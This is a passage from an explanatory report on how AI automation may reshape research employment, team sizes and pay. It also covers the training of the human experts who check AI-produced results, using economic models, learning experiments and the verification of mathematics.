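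| Share of members' tasks that AI does | Work the laboratory does, if 1 before AI | Team members, if 1 before AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.5 | 2.2 |
| 80% | 24 | 4.8 |
| 93% | 88 | 6.5 |
| 98% | 209 | 4.2 |
| 100% | 316 | 0 |

A laboratory that hired for years could thus end up as one person directing machines. But few laboratories could do 88 times as much work, and these figures depend on the assumption that a leader can always fund more work. On a fixed grant, the same laboratory would lose 9 percent of its members when AI took over half of their tasks, and 56 percent when it took over 93 percent. So teams might shrink much sooner in universities than in companies that can borrow or raise investment.

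With these values, teams shrink only in fields where fewer than 7.4 percent of tasks will always need people. In other fields they grow towards a steady size, so laboratories that handle cells or animals could keep hiring. Fourie scored 30 fields by how physical their research was before AI, and only seven fell below the threshold, led by algebra and number theory, and theoretical computer science.

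He followed 2,279 senior researchers through 36,186 papers posted online up to December 2025. He compared the number of authors per paper for researchers whose work was more physical and those whose work was less so, and found no detectable difference linked to AI. That is weak evidence that AI has no effect, because little could have happened by then. In a survey of quantitative social scientists in early 2026, only 20 percent used coding agents regularly, and most of the growth in use had come since late December 2025. A provisional extension of his data to June 2026 also showed no detectable difference.

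Fourie forecasts that team size in fully automatable fields will peak around mid-2028, with a 90 percent interval from 2027 to 2029. He takes the pace of AI progress from METR's measurements of software tasks and adds a delay for adoption. If researchers eventually let AI do between 80 and 100 percent of the tasks it could do, team size peaks in only half of his simulations, because teams start to shrink only when AI does about nine-tenths of the work. He plans to test the forecast in 2030 on algebra and number theory and on theoretical computer science. If AI has taken over enough of the work in those fields by then and author counts have not peaked, he will have to give up at least one of his main assumptions.

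Author counts are also an imperfect measure of jobs. A laboratory can hire people to write more papers with the same number of authors on each, and fellowships can pay for junior researchers it doesn't strictly need. However, the model describes the jobs that matter most to displaced workers, since newcomers join laboratories as members rather than leaders.

### Patterns that would separate the three views

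Researchers' pay could rise for several years under all three views, so pay alone can't show which is right. Figures on jobs and budgets would help.

| View | Researchers' pay | Number of researchers | Share of research spending that goes to people | New researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research goes on needing people | Rises | Falls at first, then recovers or grows | Falls, then recovers | Many come from other occupations |
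| AI does research without people | Rises, then falls to the cost of compute | Falls | Falls towards zero | Few, from anywhere |
| Few displaced workers can become researchers | Rises above that of other graduates and stays there | Hardly changes | Depends on how much AI takes over | Mostly people trained for research |

The share of research spending that goes to people should fall at first whether or not research still needs them, so the first few years could be misleading. A low share is therefore most informative in fields where compute costs very little compared with salaries. Whether research still needs people should become clear in mathematics and software well before it does in medicine.

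Another test is whether researchers' pay follows the cost of the compute that could do their work, as it should start to when AI first becomes able to do the whole job. If that cost halved and salaries in the field soon fell too, compute would probably be setting the salaries. If salaries rose instead, people would still be doing something that compute could not.

To tell whether research is short of jobs or short of suitable people, we need to know what new researchers did before. ADP's records follow individual workers month by month, so they could show how many people move into research from occupations that AI has affected. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *'It's not going away'* that ADP and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson are already using such records for a live dashboard of entry-level work. A similar dashboard for research would need to track pay as well as these moves. If few outsiders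 got in while pay rose, training would probably be the obstacle, but if pay fell, it would mean that research had stopped needing more people.

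## How many human experts remain to check AI's research

Research jobs also train people to judge research. A doctoral student who discovers that a contaminated sample produced a result that looked too good will be more suspicious next time. If AI takes over such work, research will employ fewer people immediately, and some years later fewer people will be able to tell whether a result is right. The shortage of experts would affect everyone who relies on research, including displaced workers who never wanted research jobs.

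### How quickly the stock of experts changes

Imagine a field with 100 experts whose careers last about thirty years. One in thirty retires each year, and just enough newcomers qualify to replace them. If the number of newcomers halves, the stock of experts sinks slowly towards 50:

experts after t years = 50 + 50 × e^(−t/30)

Here e is about 2.718. The table sets this case beside two others.

| Years from now | Experts if nobody new qualifies | Experts if half as many qualify | Experts if 50% more qualify |
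|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 72 | 86 | 114 |
| 20 | 51 | 76 | 124 |
| 30 | 37 | 68 | 132 |

The last column shows what research could do if it absorbed displaced workers and they became as expert as the people they joined.

The number of experts changes slowly because most of the experts of 2036 are experts already, but AI's output can grow much faster. If the amount of AI research to check doubles every two years, it will be 32 times as large in ten years. Each expert would then have 37 times as much to check as today if recruitment had halved, and 28 times as much if it had risen by half. Recruitment can't keep up in either case, so most of the checking will have to be done without experts or not at all. But the number of experts still determines how much of the checking that needs a person gets done. After thirty years, a field that had raised recruitment by half would have nearly twice as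 many experts as one that had halved it.

Training delays the effect. If it takes ten years to train an expert, halving the intake today would not affect the number of experts until 2036, and the 14 percent fall would come in 2046. If universities noticed the fall then and immediately restored the old intake, the number of experts would keep shrinking for another ten years, to 24 percent below its starting level.

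Falling student numbers are the earliest warning of a shortage of experts, and enrolment in computing has started to fall. Business Standard's *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026) reports National Student Clearinghouse figures showing that US undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12 percent in autumn 2026, while total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. Over two years, the field lost 18 percent of its undergraduates and 27 percent of its graduate students.

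If the number of new experts eventually fell by 27 percent too, the total number of experts would be about 8 percent smaller ten years after that and 17 percent smaller after thirty. The real effect may be milder, because computing was until recently one of the fastest-growing subjects, so the fall in enrolment starts from a high level, and because many graduate students take a master's degree and never do research. The press links the fall to AI and the loss of entry-level coding jobs, but the enrolment figures don't record why students chose other subjects.

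### What automating junior work does to training

Head counts assume that each newcomer ends up as good as the expert who retires. That is doubtful if AI does the work on which newcomers used to learn. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, call this break in training the "Missing Junior Loop". A simplified version of their equation is

change in expertise per year = constant × education^g × practice^(1−g) − d × expertise

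The exponent g lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much a field depends on theory. Catalini and colleagues give theoretical physics as an example of a field with a high g and entrepreneurship as one with a low g. The last term is the expertise lost each year, and d is 1/30 in the field of 100 experts.

If g is 0.5 and AI takes over three-quarters of the work on which beginners practise, the flow of new expertise halves (0.25^0.5 = 0.5), and students would need four times as much education to make up for it. With g at 0.8, the same loss of practice reduces the flow by only 24 percent. If practice disappears altogether, no amount of education creates an expert in this model, however theoretical the field.

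Juniors also learn from the people they work for. Ide (2026), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, finds that automation can damage this learning without removing any entry-level jobs. In the model, each novice works for one expert and acquires that expert's level of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people find hard to put into words. The best experts each employ several novices, so their methods spread, while the weakest experts drop out. When machines take over some junior tasks, the best experts need fewer novices. The novices they no longer hire work for weaker experts, learn less, and later have less to teach.

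With Ide's illustrative values, automation slows growth, but output takes decades to fall below what it would have been without automation. Automation cuts the number of novices per expert from 1.7 to 1.2. Output immediately rises 68 percent above the level without automation, partly because machines do the tasks better and partly because the freed novices let more experts set up teams. But if each period in the model lasts ten years, growth falls from about 2.7 to 0.9 percent a year. The lead shrinks to 41 percent after ten years and 19 percent after twenty, and disappears after about thirty. After forty years, output is 16 percent lower than it would have been.

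Those values are not estimates. In a 2025 version of the paper, which used a somewhat different model, Ide calculated that automating entry-level work with AI could lower American growth by 0.05 to 0.35 percentage points a year. Ignoring the initial gain, that would leave income per person 2 to 16 percent lower after fifty years.

Some of the evidence that the first employer matters comes from research careers. Ide cites Paul Oyer's study of academic economists, which found that those who got jobs at higher-ranked institutions because they happened to enter a good job market remained more productive researchers throughout their careers. Ide also cites a history of nuclear weapons by Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who argue from British and Soviet experience that losing one generation of engineers can erase essential know-how, so that anyone building the weapons afterwards would almost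 have to reinvent them.

If AI lets the best scientists run many more projects, they may instead take on more novices in total, even though each project needs fewer. Fourie's model includes such a period, with laboratories growing for years before they shrink. Ide thinks the early evidence on junior hiring fits displacement better, but nobody has yet tracked where the displaced juniors go or whom they learn from.

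The third mechanism works through pay. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) models a career in which people must do junior work before senior work. Automating the junior work lowers junior pay and raises senior pay. Young people give less weight to income that arrives decades later, so the career becomes less attractive even if its total pay has not changed.

In an example with values close to the paper's, a career pays 35 in its first twenty years and 65 in its next twenty. At an interest rate of 10 percent a year, a payment twenty years away is worth about 15 percent of its face value, so the career is worth 44.7 to someone starting out. If automation moves 3 from junior to senior pay, the career's value falls by almost 6 percent. Fewer people enter, and a generation later there are fewer experienced workers. The economy's long-run output falls if the machines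 are only slightly cheaper than the juniors they replace, and rises by less than it could have if the savings are large.

Asriyan and colleagues apply the model to industrial robots, which they estimate could do 21 percent of junior tasks and 6 percent of senior ones. With cost savings of 30 percent, robots raise output by 2.6 percent, compared with 3.5 percent if workers had ignored the timing of their pay. Data on American industries since 1980 fit the mechanism. Where the tasks robots could do were mainly junior ones, employment fell further, the workforce grew older, and pay rose more steeply with age. The additional fall in employment was about 10 percent for each standard deviation of this bias toward junior tasks. These findings are correlations, and they may not carry over from industry to research. But research already pays badly at first, so a further cut in junior pay might deter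 many candidates. It would deter a displaced worker of 45 even more, since fewer years of senior pay would follow.

Ide disagrees with Asriyan and colleagues about whether anyone should intervene. In Ide's model, the best experts automate too much because novices can't afford to pay to work alongside them, so the economy can end up worse off than it would have been without automation. In Asriyan and colleagues' model, the market is efficient, and any policy that preserved junior work would hurt someone, such as the senior workers whose pay has risen. The problem Ide describes may be milder in research than in law or banking, because grants and fellowships already pay for much of a researcher's training.

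Past automation of office work shows that a profession can shrink while its wages rise. Autor and Thompson's *Beyond Job Displacement* compares two occupations that computers changed over four decades. Software took over the simpler tasks of accounting clerks, whose wages rose by 39 percent while their employment fell by 32 percent. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks instead, and their wages fell by 13 percent while their employment grew by 175 percent. If AI took only the simpler research tasks, researchers would become fewer and better paid, as accounting clerks did, so their high pay would not show that expertise was secure.

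Supervisors may also find it harder to see who is becoming an expert. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Wang, 2025) models the market for research assistants who accept low pay in the hope of a good recommendation and a doctoral place. In the model, AI lets assistants hand in polished work without much thought, which Wang calls "effort laundering". Supervisors who want many papers use AI to automate work and hire assistants to manage projects, while those who want better papers train assistants to have ideas. The first group could employ many newcomers and still produce few experts. The model doesn't estimate how common either group is.

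### Whether people learn while AI helps them

The models assume that people learn less when AI does the work. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 mostly confirm this for people who let AI supply the answers, but some find that people learn more with AI when they ask it to explain.

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) describes a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. The students with GPT-4 did 48 percent better than the others during practice but 17 percent worse in an exam taken without it. A version of the AI that acted as a tutor largely removed the harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026).

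Even brief use of AI can weaken people's unaided work. In the first experiment in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people worked on fraction problems, 191 of them with an AI assistant that gave solutions on request. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone the same three problems. The people who had used AI did worse and gave up more readily. Across all the trials, which had 1,222 participants, they did about 0.42 standard deviations worse, which would put a typical AI user at the 34th percentile of the people who had worked alone. The loss was concentrated among those who had asked for solutions instead of hints.

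*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) comes closest to measuring the skills that checking requires. Its 52 participants, mostly junior software engineers, had to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help finished no faster on average and scored 17 percent lower on a test of how well they understood the library, read code and found errors in it. InfoQ (2026) reports that engineers who asked the AI about concepts scored 65 percent or more, while those who left the coding to it scored below 40 percent. The engineers chose how to use the AI, so those who asked about concepts may have scored higher because they were keener to learn.

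AI can also help people learn. The review *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a supervised trial by Contractor and Reyes (2026) with 211 participants, in which access to an AI assistant raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations. Most of the gain remained a week later. It came mainly from people who had used the assistant for explanations. Those who had used it to write text lost their gains once they had to work without it.

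Someone who learned with AI may also look more capable than they are. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, had people solve logic puzzles before, during and after a period with AI help, and varied how much each request for help cost. People asked more often when help cost less. Those who asked did worse afterwards, and their scores with AI overstated how well they would do alone. A laboratory that promoted assistants based on their AI-assisted work would overestimate their ability in the same way.

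Expertise could also shrink without anyone retiring, if existing experts lose skill. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, reports that 19 experienced doctors working without the AI found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients in the three months before its introduction and in 22.4 percent in the three months after. Differences in patients or season might explain part of the fall, because the study did not randomly assign doctors to use the AI.

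There is little evidence on how using AI affects people's ability to check its work. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites a several-week experiment in which people's accuracy on new items just after using AI declined, and another that found neither lost skill nor learning. None of these studies followed researchers through a doctorate, and a few hours with fractions or a programming library may be a poor guide to ten years of training. The studies suggest that people can still become experts while using AI if they use it to understand the work, which takes longer than asking it for the answer.

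*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) shows how such choices could add up across a community. The Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) explains the model with a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug and posts the solution online, where others can learn from it. If AI fixes the bug, the engineer still gets a working program, but nobody writes the explanation. In the model, general knowledge goes out of date unless people keep adding to it. Once it falls below a critical level, learning becomes less rewarding, people learn even less, and the knowledge eventually disappears.

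In the model, general knowledge collapses only if AI advice passes a certain accuracy and people respond by sharply cutting their own effort, a condition that *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) says summaries of the model often omit. Research seems better protected than most work because a doctorate forces people to learn, and in the model compulsory training leaves general knowledge reduced but not gone. Collapse also becomes less likely if AI adds knowledge of its own, as it now does in mathematics. The Stone Center describes Acemoglu and colleagues' remedy as a temporary halt to AI agents, followed by a permanent limit on their accuracy. Research would lose some correct results under this remedy, but it would keep people who can tell whether results are correct.

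### Checking in mathematics

In mathematics, AI can now produce results faster than experts can read them. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Mowshowitz notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. The three withdrawals don't measure the error rate, since nobody could have read all 722 manuscripts in a day.

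About 45 percent of them came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Lean is a language for writing proofs so precisely that a program can verify every step. An expert still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original problem, which takes much less time than following the proof.

Suppose an expert needs a week to check a manuscript without a formal proof and half a day to check one with it. One person would then need between eight and nine years to check the 397 manuscripts without formal proofs, and less than a year to check the other 325. If none had come with a formal proof, the whole set would have taken nearly sixteen years. Even with that saving, the manuscripts without formal proofs from this single release would occupy a small department for a year.

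Experts also do more than look for errors. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a fast algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quotes them as saying that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". They described their own part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying. The three still had research to do, but it was work for specialists. Specialists usually learn to judge ideas like these by trying to come up with their own, which is the part the AI did here.

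### What could take the place of expert time

Formal proof helps check results in mathematics, theoretical computer science and some software, where a result follows from stated assumptions. No program can formally prove that a drug works, that a material has the reported structure, or that survey respondents told the truth. Checking such results often means repeating the experiment or knowing how the original could have gone wrong. Other chemists, for example, disputed the new compounds reported by the Berkeley robotic laboratory. Biology, medicine, materials science and the social sciences therefore depend most on human experts, and a fall in their number would be hardest to see in these fields.

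AI reviewers could work in any field. If they cut the time an expert needed per paper from a week to a day, each expert could check five times as many papers. That would make up for a far larger loss of experts than any in the table, but if AI's output doubled every two years, the growth would cancel the gain in less than five years. For the experts to keep up, the AI reviewers would have to keep improving as fast as the output grew.

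Catalini and colleagues warn that an AI reviewer tends to miss the same errors as the AI that did the work. If two independent checks each miss one error in ten, only one error in a hundred gets past both. If the second check has the same blind spots as the first, one in ten still gets through, but people feel safer because there were two checks. An expert who learned the subject in another way is valuable because they make different mistakes. By this argument, even a few experts are worth keeping in fields where AI does most of the reviewing, although different AI systems might also make different mistakes.

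Checking AI's work could become the new job in research. Catalini and colleagues expect people to set the aims and check the results while machines do everything in between. OpenAI's agents still fail at more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. But checking would suit few displaced workers, because it calls for the judgment that people used to acquire in the junior jobs AI is taking. It might not last either, because each correction an expert makes can become training data for the next AI. Experts gain little by refusing to provide that data, since others will accept the money.

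Newcomers might learn to check without holding a junior job first. Catalini and colleagues hope newcomers can do this through simulated practice, in which AI invents realistic cases for a trainee to work through. In their equation, an hour of perfect simulation counts as much as an hour of real work. Simulation suits mathematics and programming well, because AI can write many flawed proofs and a computer can confirm whether the trainee has found the flaw. It is harder to simulate a cell culture contaminated in a way nobody has thought of. The trainee also earns nothing while practising, so a displaced worker with a family would need a grant.

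The law is starting to create some jobs checking AI. Illinois will require large AI developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Congress require outside testing and put evaluators inside the companies. Such rules could make a big difference to the few companies they cover, but they would create few jobs. If ten companies each needed fifty auditors, the 500 jobs would equal about 0.02 percent of American researchers on the narrow count. Auditors also need experience in AI research, so at first they would come from laboratories that need them too. The total number of experts would grow only if the audit teams hired and trained beginners.
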